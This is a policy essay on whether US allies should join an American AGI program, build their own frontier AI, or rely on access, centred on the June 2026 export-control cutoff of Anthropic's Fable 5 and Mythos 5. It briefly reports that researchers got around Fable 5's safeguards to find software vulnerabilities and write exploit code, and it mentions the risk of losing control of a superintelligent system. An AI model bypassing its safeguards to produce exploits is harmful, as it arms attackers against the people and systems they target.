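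Export controls could have a similar effect. Harris and Harris want the United States to replace its lists of banned chip buyers with lists of approved ones, to stop Chinese firms from evading the rules through shell companies. Their target is China, and they don't propose denying chips to allies. But a French lab would then need American approval to buy chips, which a later administration could refuse.

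Withholding chips could backfire. Barnett and Scher list possible side effects of export controls, including alienating allies and pushing companies towards Chinese chips. A lab cut off from American chips would have an obvious reason to try Chinese hardware, and its government would have less reason to help enforce American restrictions on China.

### Whether the program would provoke a more dangerous race

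*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. For the sake of argument, it accepts the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. On those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons to attack its data centres before the project was finished. Secrecy wouldn't prevent this, because a project that large would be almost impossible to hide. Harris and Harris agree that China would know about it from the start.

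If the United States won the race, it might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army, or the few people in charge might use it to end American democracy. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back and each races only because it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Reliable inspections could stop a race driven by mistrust, and Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look different enough from civilian AI for inspectors to recognise it.

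Harris and Harris reply that the race has already begun. They cite a Chinese plan to invest one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, announced within days of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. A plan of that size probably took longer than a few days to prepare, so the timing is weak evidence that China responds to American announcements. They also report that none of the national security professionals they interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and that the technology for reliable monitoring is years away. This is the main disagreement between the two works, since inspections can't prevent a race if nobody can carry them out in time.

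Neither side settles whether a US program should include allies. Katzke and Futerman criticize a plan that already involves a coalition of democracies, and on their assumptions China would have good reason to fear superintelligence whether the US controlled it alone or with the UK and Japan. Their argument favors an allied program only if one also accepts Belfield's claim that a coalition would be more open and less able to plan a surprise attack.

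Their reasoning suggests that excluded allies would also have something to fear. They say that superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it arrived suddenly and could defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. If it arrived gradually, other countries could keep up, and the United States would gain much less by refusing to share it. But a system that could disable Russian or Chinese nuclear forces could presumably disable British and French ones too. Britain and France are unlikely to bomb an American data centre in response, but both would have a strong reason to want their own frontier AI programs.

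## The case for an allied program without the United States

An allied program without the United States would pool the money, chips and researchers of several middle powers, meaning states with real economic or technical weight other than the United States and China. They would train frontier AI that Washington couldn't switch off. Supporters' cost estimates range from tens of billions of dollars to half a trillion, and the European governments that took the first steps in 2026 committed far less than even the lowest estimate.

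### Why an ally might want its own frontier system

Anton Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) gives the most complete version of the argument. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote it in response to the June 2026 cutoff. He assumes that the best AI systems are so much better than the rest that they give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage. He argues that allies can't rely on buying access to these systems, because an American president can act alone and in a hurry, Congress is too paralysed to restrain him, and in June the allies lost access as a side effect of a decision about US domestic cybersecurity. If both points are right, a state without a frontier system is at the mercy of those that have one, so a state that wants to stay independent must own one, whatever it costs.

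A US national program would make access even less reliable, because an ally cut off by the merged lab would have no other American seller to try.

The claim that the frontier is decisive is harder to judge, because it depends on how quickly a small lead grows. Leicht gave the careers organisation 80,000 Hours the example of an American AI that discovers a useful new material a few months before a European one does. If both sides then need 24 months to manufacture a product, the lead hardly matters. But if AI and automated factories speed up manufacturing, the Americans could test their product, feed the results back into the AI and start on the next version while the Europeans were still working on their first.

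Leicht thinks that trying to save money by staying a few months behind the leaders would fail for two kinds of lab. A lab that does all its own research but works four months slower would cost almost as much as a leading lab, and few customers would have a reason to choose it. A lab that copies the leaders needs access to their models, which the leaders may stop releasing. And if a lead of a few months is decisive, neither kind of lab could protect its country.

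Leicht doubts his own premises. He says that followers may be good enough, that the United States may be more reliable than it looks, or that the current approach to AI may stall. He would rather the Americans built the models while allies supplied equipment, factories and data centres in exchange for access. He therefore offers the essay both to readers who will take it as a plan and to readers who will take it as a reductio ad absurdum, showing that what the plan requires is impossible. According to the interview's summary, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), he thinks middle powers should build their own models, but in the interview itself he says he isn't yet convinced. He would change his mind if Washington blocked the deals he prefers and allied governments showed a real willingness to pay. An American-only national program might well meet the first condition.

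### Who would join, and who might leave

Leicht thinks no single government could pay for the project. Capital markets outside the United States are too shallow, so treasuries would have to provide most of the money, and only a bloc of countries could withstand American pressure. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia could come together quickly. Europe has money and industry but no frontier lab and not enough compute. Canada would bring researchers, and both Canada and Australia could host data centres. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand could also cooperate.

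Leicht would also invite the UK, Japan and South Korea, but he doesn't expect them to join reliably. They need American security guarantees, and he told 80,000 Hours that they still feel fairly good about their arrangements with Washington. They would be giving those up for a partnership with the EU, which has repeatedly failed to build what it announced. Their absence would weaken the program, because Britain has an unusually capable government and AI talent, while Japan and South Korea make parts of the chip supply chain that the others can't replace. Leicht notes that relations with Washington can sour quickly, as Canada's did, and he would let latecomers in on less favorable terms.

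Even committed members might defect. Washington could offer one country huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain, for example, would refuse. Every member might prefer a lasting coalition to none, but still do better by taking a private deal while the others keep paying. A government that expects its partners to leave also has a reason to leave first, because Washington has no need to offer good terms once the coalition has collapsed.

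Leicht's remedy is to make members commit most of their money, researchers and infrastructure at the start. In the interview he goes further on money, saying governments should put it into a shared fund on the first day and never get it back. The project could then survive a member's departure because the cash would remain, but it is less clear that this would stop anyone leaving. A government considering an American offer in the third year could not recover its contribution either way, so it would compare the offer with what it would still gain by staying, mainly access to the model and a vote on its use. Those benefits would be smallest in the early years, before there was a model.

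Money is also the easiest contribution to make irrevocable. Canada couldn't recover its payment, but it could still cut the power to a data centre on its territory, and its researchers could resign. Members would need to put the chips in several countries, or accept that whichever government hosted most of them could threaten to halt the project to get what it wanted.

### What half a trillion dollars would buy

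Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, which he calls an educated guess. He thinks Europe, Canada, the UK, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford it together, though without the British, Japanese and Korean shares the EU would have to pay most of it. He expects the price to rise by at least $100 billion for every six months of delay, as chips get scarcer and the American labs pull further ahead. He gave that estimate on 19 June 2026, so by his reckoning the price had reached roughly $600 billion by December.

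Treasuries would have to fund the project as they fund warplanes, without expecting a financial return. The money would go to a new company, organised like an American frontier lab, that would hire engineers away from existing labs at very high salaries. Each government would pass on its instructions through an appointed "czar" who understood the technology, and ministers would otherwise leave the company alone.

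Leicht says the coalition shouldn't start by giving money to any existing institution. Mistral and Cohere would therefore have to compete with the project for engineers and chips instead of forming its core. A citizens-only US program might make recruitment easier for everyone outside it, since it would turn away foreign researchers who already know how a frontier lab works.

Two of the project's main inputs would come from the United States. Leicht guesses it would need about 3 million chips of the class of Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia's AI processors. It would also need coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision, because he thinks they now do much of the work in frontier labs. He suggests finding an American lab that doesn't take the Europeans seriously and buying, say, 3,000 seats on OpenAI's Codex for a billion euros. The project would then train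 its own coding model as quickly as possible. It could start from Chinese open models instead, but he thinks that would make an already difficult task harder.

A US merger would do the most damage to this part of the plan. An independent OpenAI might sell those seats for the money, but a national program would answer to the officials the project was meant to escape. The merger would give allies a better reason to build their own system but take away one of the easiest ways to start. Leicht expects the project won't happen.

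### A cheaper partnership

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues are much more optimistic in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published in November 2025. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and work at institutions such as the Paris Peace Forum, Mila in Montreal and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They write for "AI bridge powers", countries with real AI resources but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone, and don't specify which of these countries would join.

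Their partnership would have a few core research sites, fewer than one per member state, and could also use data centres in other member countries. Members could contribute money, compute, data or researchers, and their rights to use the models might depend on how much they gave. The memo draws partly on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which shares its costs in proportion to what members can contribute. Appointed managers would run the partnership under the members' oversight, without seeking consensus on every decision. National AI companies would adapt the shared model and build products on it. Mistral could do well from that, but it would have given up building its own frontier models, much as it would under Belfield's American-led partnership.

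The memo projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion, with infrastructure costs in the tens of billions. Leicht's $500 billion estimate is higher partly because it covers a complete competitor for four years, while the memo prices one run and one cluster at a time. But the memo's figures also look low. It projects a $1.1 billion training run for 2026, though according to its notes, Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion by then, and the method behind the figures has significant limitations.

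The partnership would save money by relying on new methods instead of matching American spending. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and Mistral as labs that came fairly close to the frontier for less money. They hope the partnership will reach the frontier and perhaps pass it, but say it "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful. A model somewhat behind the best could still run a tax office or hospital without exposing its records to a foreign company, and having it would help members bargain over international rules.

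The cheaper version of the partnership wouldn't solve the problem that Leicht describes, though. The memo itself argues at length that following the leaders leaves a country weak, and concludes that only models competitive with the frontier would end the dependence. So the cheaper version would deliver many of the side benefits but only part of the protection from coercion.

The memo's case on talent rests on a count in which 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That count would include a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California and may not want to go home. Citations are also weak evidence of who can run a training job on 100,000 chips, a skill that few people outside the leading labs have had the chance to learn.

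Compute is a bigger weakness. According to figures cited in the memo, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing capacity equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, against about 1.08 million in the United States. Under the memo's plan, new European data centres would close some of that gap, but a note in the memo acknowledges that this depends on continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell. The US government might not let those sales continue after shutting its allies out of a national AGI program.

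### What European governments had committed by December 2026

The closest thing to a joint lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the European Commission's support. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) calls it a historic public-private initiative for research into sovereign AI, though the details are more modest than that description.

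According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the French presidency values the resources for the lab's first phase at more than €1 billion, not all of it in cash. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years as a mix of money, computing time and engineering help. The launch document doesn't specify how much of this the lab will receive. The two named partners are Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, and the American chipmaker AMD, so even this lab would depend partly on a company that Washington can regulate.

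The seven governments have promised less than the companies. They are studying whether to provide 100 million hours of GPU time a year for five years, on public machines they haven't yet named. (GPUs are the processors that train most AI models.) That would keep about 11,400 chips busy all year, fewer than half the number in Jupiter, a German supercomputer. Leicht's 3 million chips would use up a year's allowance in about 33 hours.

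EFAI may not try to build a frontier model in the usual sense. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says the lab will work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027. But Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* describes a non-profit lab that will look beyond today's large language models, at simulating the physical world, new training methods and tools for scientific discovery. This could turn out to be a cheap and clever bet if the current approach to AI stalls, but otherwise EFAI offers members little protection against being cut off. The public body that is supposed to own the lab doesn't exist yet, and each country still has to approve its participation.

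Other European plans would add computing capacity. On 30 July 2026, the EU invited bids for seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The Blueprint had projected that five would be running by 2027, with at least 100,000 chips each. That date now looks unlikely, since bidding has only just opened and Leicht's benchmark for building a big data centre is 18 to 24 months. Even if used only for a frontier project, seven sites of 100,000 chips would provide less than a quarter of what he thinks it needs.

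In September, nineteen EU countries signed a manifesto for a shared network of AI services under German coordination. Key4biz's *AI, 19 Paesi UE al lavoro su una nuova infrastruttura federata* reports that they want to do more than fund a single European language model, with an emphasis on industry. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* gives similar advice. It says the most realistic opening for middle powers is in physical and industrial AI, where their factories, robots and operating data still matter. This is a reasonable strategy for staying useful to the Americans, but it wouldn't give Europe a frontier system.

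The December summit also produced a joint pledge from eight large European companies. CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos* reports that Mistral and ASML plan to build computing infrastructure in Europe to train and run advanced models. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion in total. The Commission is still setting up a fund that could invest in AI and chip companies. Macron said Europe could win the race, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, but nothing announced that week came near the sums Leicht thinks it would take.

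Every government behind these steps is in the EU. Canada and Australia, the other two members of Leicht's likely coalition, are not involved so far, although the EFAI consortium is meant to be open to more states.

### Belfield's fallback

Belfield discusses a joint allied project mainly as a way to influence Washington. If the United States insisted on excluding its allies, they could pool the chipmaking, researchers and cheap electricity that they would otherwise have brought to the American-led project. His paper cites a 2024 report that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years, which could have formed the core of the project. EFAI's first phase is worth about 1% of that.

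The threat could work even if the allied project never reached the frontier. Resources that went to it would be unavailable to the Americans, so an American-only program would lose ground to China. Belfield thinks a US government that understood this would include the allies from the start.

But Belfield sees a serious problem in the East Asian allies' dependence on American protection. If Washington threatened to withdraw it, they would have to defend themselves, or Britain and France would have to extend their nuclear umbrellas to East Asia. He finds both doubtful. His fallback also depends on more of the reluctant countries than Leicht's does, because it needs East Asian factories and British researchers from the beginning. Without them, the program would have only Dutch machinery, Canadian researchers and a lot of electricity.

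### What the allies could withhold

The best-known source of allied leverage is ASML, whose extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the most advanced chips. The machines cost $250–400 million each, according to American Affairs, a US policy journal. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), legal scholars who study the regulatory conflict over chips, say ASML gives Europe "great leverage".

Each side's leverage depends partly on timing. A Dutch ban on exporting new ASML machines would hurt the US program only when chip factories needed to expand. A US ban on Nvidia's sales to Europe would almost immediately hurt an allied project still filling its data centres. The Netherlands could do faster damage by also stopping maintenance and spare parts, but many of ASML's most advanced machines are in Taiwan, at TSMC, which makes the chips the allied project would be trying to buy.

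South Korea could act more quickly. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, and two of the three big makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are Korean. A halt in Korean memory shipments would reduce the output of new AI chips within months, although the third maker, Micron, is American and would presumably give the US program priority. Japan supplies chipmaking equipment and materials that would also be hard to replace quickly. But Leicht expects both countries, among others, to stay out, and ASML would be the only strong source of leverage for his likely coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia.

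Washington also has some control over ASML. American Affairs notes that the company grew largely out of the remnants of US technology companies. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013, and US export rules can reach foreign-made equipment that contains American parts or technology. Blocking those parts would hurt the United States too, because TSMC and Intel also need the machines. Still, the Dutch government couldn't assume that ASML could keep building them for customers Europe chose.

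The United States could also retaliate in ways unrelated to chips. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that Washington might impose tariffs, stop sharing intelligence or reduce its help with European security, including over Ukraine. He admits that no clever AI policy would prevent this. He also thinks that denying chips to Europe is less risky for Washington than denying them to China, because China might respond by building its own chip industry, while Europe would probably go without.

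Leicht would therefore use the supply chain to strike a bargain. The coalition would keep selling its equipment and components only to the American side, and in return it could buy some of the finished chips. It would back the offer with a threat to limit supplies or, in the extreme, to sell to China. Leicht also hopes that American officials will expect the project to fail like earlier European ones and won't bother to stop it until the chips are installed. That seems plausible while AI is mainly a commercial business. But a government that had just merged its own labs for national security would be much more likely to notice, and it would want the same chips for itself.

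*The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, says that ASML gave the Dutch almost no real leverage in negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure, because the United States could threaten them over security, finance and trade. But the Netherlands was acting alone, and guywj thinks a group of allies could do better. He proposes that they first pool what they control, including Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British talent, and use it to demand access to American frontier models. If Washington refused, the coalition could build its own.

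This would test whether the allies can stick together before anyone spends $500 billion. guywj admits that Washington could break up his coalition in the same way, one member at a time. It would also warn the Americans, whose program could stockpile memory and spare parts and look for other suppliers during the talks. Leicht estimates that every six months of delay would add $100 billion to the cost of the allies' alternative.

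## The case for relying on access to American models, and the June 2026 cutoff

The cheapest choice for an ally is to let American companies build frontier AI and pay to use it. The ally's own labs would stay private and somewhat behind the frontier. Its government would negotiate access and try to ensure that cutting it off would also hurt the United States. Leicht prefers this to allies spending half a trillion dollars on their own project, as long as Washington is willing to make deals. The first serious test of this strategy came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using two Anthropic models and the company took both offline worldwide.

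### Why an ally might prefer to buy

A French factory that uses AI to schedule its machines doesn't need the model to be French. If most of the economic gain from AI comes from using it, an ally could skip a project like Leicht's and spend a fraction of the cost on the electricity, data centres and worker training it would need whoever built the model. It would also have a frontier model now instead of in four years.

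Early access matters most in cybersecurity, because a model that finds flaws in software is most useful to a bank or power company before attackers have one just as good. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) gives cybersecurity as a reason for allied access, since G7 countries could use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China.

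Mistral and Cohere could stay in business under this arrangement by selling models that run on a customer's own servers and by keeping essential services running if access to American models failed. But customers who wanted the best model would buy an American one.

An ally is hard to cut off only if the United States would lose something by doing so. The ally could supply parts to the chip industry, become a large market for American AI companies, or host the data centres they use to serve their customers. Hosting gives less protection than it seems to, because a US order binds an American company wherever its servers are. After a cutoff, the ally would still have the chips but no American models to run on them, though its own labs could put the chips to good use.

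Foreign revenue probably protects allies' access better while the American companies are private. A company that stands to lose its foreign customers has a strong reason to fight an order cutting them off, and it has lawyers and lobbyists in Washington. Under a national AGI program, allies would lose that advocate.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It made Fable 5 available to the general public with strong safeguards. It gave access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

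Three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington, the company received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

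Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The R Street Institute explains that a nationality rule works badly for a cloud service. People sign up with an email address and can disguise their location with a VPN, and nothing in the directive stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner.

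The letter gave no details of the security concern. It later emerged that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export control was a last resort against something close to a working cyber weapon.

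Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if the results are right, the ban denied foreign attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic also objected that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

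The administration and Anthropic were already in a dispute. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export control. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Allied users may therefore have lost access partly because of this dispute, which did not involve them.

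### How US law treated a prompt as an export

US export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a British engineer in California, the law can treat this as an export to Britain, known as a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

Under the deemed-export rule, a release to a British engineer counts as an export to Britain, and Commerce can set easier terms for Britain than for China. The June letter removed that distinction by requiring a licence for every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this was odd because the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce didn't explain in the letter what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

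Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence and takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. An ally reading the published regulations on 11 June would therefore have had no warning. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June letter was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

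It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that in 2016 it said "potential access" to a technology isn't a release of it. Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though people can, with effort, work backwards from them to the source code.

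Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks the legal framework is at least plausible on its face, and that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. But he doubts that this would justify a ban on all foreign use unless Anthropic's filters had failed. He also argues that a bill the House passed in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access suggests that existing law doesn't already cover it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo.

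This shouldn't comfort allies much. Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, and the first lawsuit that Harvard Law Review mentions came eleven days later. Congress could also remove the doubt by passing the remote-access bill.

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Commerce on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who in the administration could restore access and on what criteria. Since members of Congress had to ask, a minister in Ottawa or Tokyo probably did not know either.

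### How access returned

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the ban on Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), dropped the licence requirement for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. About 100 organisations, which Anthropic described as American, regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The French government still had no access to Mythos 5, even though French engineers working at those organisations did.

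Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also wrongly flagged more harmless requests.

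Anthropic's further promises to the US government included earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, a "significant compute allocation" for government research, and threat reports before publication. It announced no equivalent promises to allied governments. On 30 June it was still working with Washington to restore its international partners' access to Mythos 5. An update on 1 July reported that access to both models was back but did not specify which foreign partners that included.

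### What allied governments said and did

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, which let the allies raise the matter directly with the Americans. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that delegates discussed exemptions with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The trusted partners could be countries or companies, according to The National (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron also held discussions with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and planned to push for European access.

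The summit produced a statement but no access to American models. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The exemption scheme was still under discussion. Canada and Japan joined this response as G7 members, and neither gained a separate exemption from it. When Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" nine days later, the organisations that benefited were in the United States.

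The European Commission began by assessing the practical consequences. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). By 25 June, Brussels was in talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off.

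National politicians were angrier. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among those who called for AI sovereignty. They agree on little else, so the idea now has support well beyond one party. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted close coordination with Washington but also wanted Europe to catch up, which is roughly the strategy of relying on American access, with a fallback.

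European spending on AI is harder to connect to the cutoff. The EU had planned its AI gigafactories long before June. The joint European lab, EFAI, is far too small to replace American models, and neither project gives anyone a legal right to use an American system.

### Access decisions after June

The government soon also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

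Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but this didn't protect British users from the June order. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed US official on the reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

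The British government lobbied privately while playing down the problem in public. The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with persuading the Americans. He was about to give a speech arguing that Britain should develop more of its own technology.

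Britain's success was limited. American companies may now let AISI test a model before release, but they don't have to. The reversal also did nothing to help British electricity companies use these models to protect the power grid.

In November the United States signed an agreement with nine partners to protect AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promised to cooperate against theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect ports, energy and computer networks. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds that they will set up working groups on subjects including AI adoption. It also reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission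 were expected to sign the following week, but Canada was on neither list.

Neither report mentions a right to use American models. The working groups might eventually produce one, but so far the allies seem to have promised help with supply chains, their strongest leverage, without getting guaranteed access in return.

### Whether a cutoff could last

The June cutoff supports Leicht's point that allies can lose access as a side effect. Britain and Japan had done nothing to prompt it, but during a dispute with an American company, the Commerce Department wrote a rule that covered all foreigners.

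The June 2026 cutoff also gives some support to the more hopeful view that cutting off allies harms the United States too much to last. Fable 5 was available again after 18 days, and Britain's testing problem took only a few weeks to resolve. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole US AI industry. But Lutnick cited Anthropic's work on security as the reason for lifting the controls, and there is no public evidence that allied complaints or lost foreign sales were decisive.

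Americans also bore much of the disruption, because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. If the labs start checking passports or employers, a future administration could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing voters, and that kind of cutoff could last much longer. The partial reopening on 26 June came close to this, because American organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

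The June outage was also fairly mild. Allied users still had Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models, so we can infer little from it about what Washington would do in a total cutoff or how long it could sustain one.

The hopeful view is therefore more convincing for mass-market products like Fable 5, which earn money from customers everywhere, than for systems that officials regard as weapons. Mythos 5.1 was still limited to American organisations in September. A national AGI program would probably restrict more of its models in this way, and it would depend less on foreign sales.

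### What would bind Washington

An access agreement would have to define the models it covers by their abilities, so that it also covers later versions and versions with fewer safeguards. A June deal that named only Mythos 5 would have been out of date by September.

It would also have to define the users. Lutnick's letter of 26 June is a workable template because it lists organisations and automatically covers their foreign employees. An ally would want its ministries, infrastructure companies and AI labs on the list, along with its citizens who work at American labs.

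Washington won't promise to keep a dangerous model running, so the agreement would need rules for suspensions. These could require the United States to share its evidence, switch off only the risky function where possible, and let the suspension expire after two weeks unless it gave reasons to renew it. Anthropic's eventual fix shows that a narrow suspension can work. The new classifier blocks the reported technique and sends those requests to an older model, while users keep access to the rest of Fable 5.

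The legal form matters at least as much. A memorandum with a company, such as Britain's with Google DeepMind, can't override an export order. The Commerce Department could write an exemption for allies into its regulations, but a later administration could remove it. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which had briefly put model weights on the control list.

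A statute would be stronger because a president couldn't repeal it alone. Congress could forbid Commerce to use "is informed" letters against listed allies without notice and evidence. Rozenshtein already wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch models on and off. A president might still try emergency sanctions powers, which cover some dealings that export law doesn't, but according to Harvard Law Review they would be an even weaker basis for a ban like the one in June.

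Allies would therefore want some protection that doesn't depend on American law. They could ask for a sealed copy of the weights on their own servers, which they could open only after a cutoff. This would let them keep running the last version, though it might be badly out of date within months. They could also tie the agreement to chip supplies, so that if an American suspension went beyond the agreed limit, the Netherlands could hold back ASML's machines or South Korea could hold back its memory chips.

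The agreement would also have to bind whoever took over the American labs. A contract with OpenAI might not survive a merger, and the new program would have little reason to offer the same terms. Allied governments would have a better chance of getting such an agreement before a merger.

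## Which government could command Google DeepMind's London staff and technology

The US government could probably take control of most of Google DeepMind's technology without British help, because an American company owns it and keeps much of it on American servers. It has far less power over the London staff, because no American law can make them move to California, though British law cannot make them stay either. British ministers have broad formal powers over the technology, but Google would probably have obeyed the US government before ministers used those powers.

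### What DeepMind consists of and where it is

Alphabet, which is incorporated in Delaware and run from California, owns DeepMind through Google. DeepMind still has its headquarters in London (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). The directors of its British company have duties under British law, but Google can replace them. The company earns its income by doing research for other Alphabet companies, which suggests that much of what it invents belongs to Google from the start.

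Google doesn't publish a breakdown of DeepMind's staff by city or nationality, and there is no public figure for London's share. In 2024, nearly 200 employees signed a letter about military work. Press reports put that at about 5% of DeepMind's staff, which implies around 4,000 people worldwide. Many of them are in California, where Google Brain was based before it merged with DeepMind in 2023.

It is also unclear where Google trains Gemini. *Google DeepMind & DOE Partner on Genesis* (Kohli and Lue, 2025) states only that it trains on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google's technical reports describe training runs spread over several unnamed data centres. Most of Google's largest data centres are in the United States, so the biggest runs probably take place there. Some Gemini weights are also in Britain, because Google offers British customers a few smaller Gemini models that run on servers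 there.

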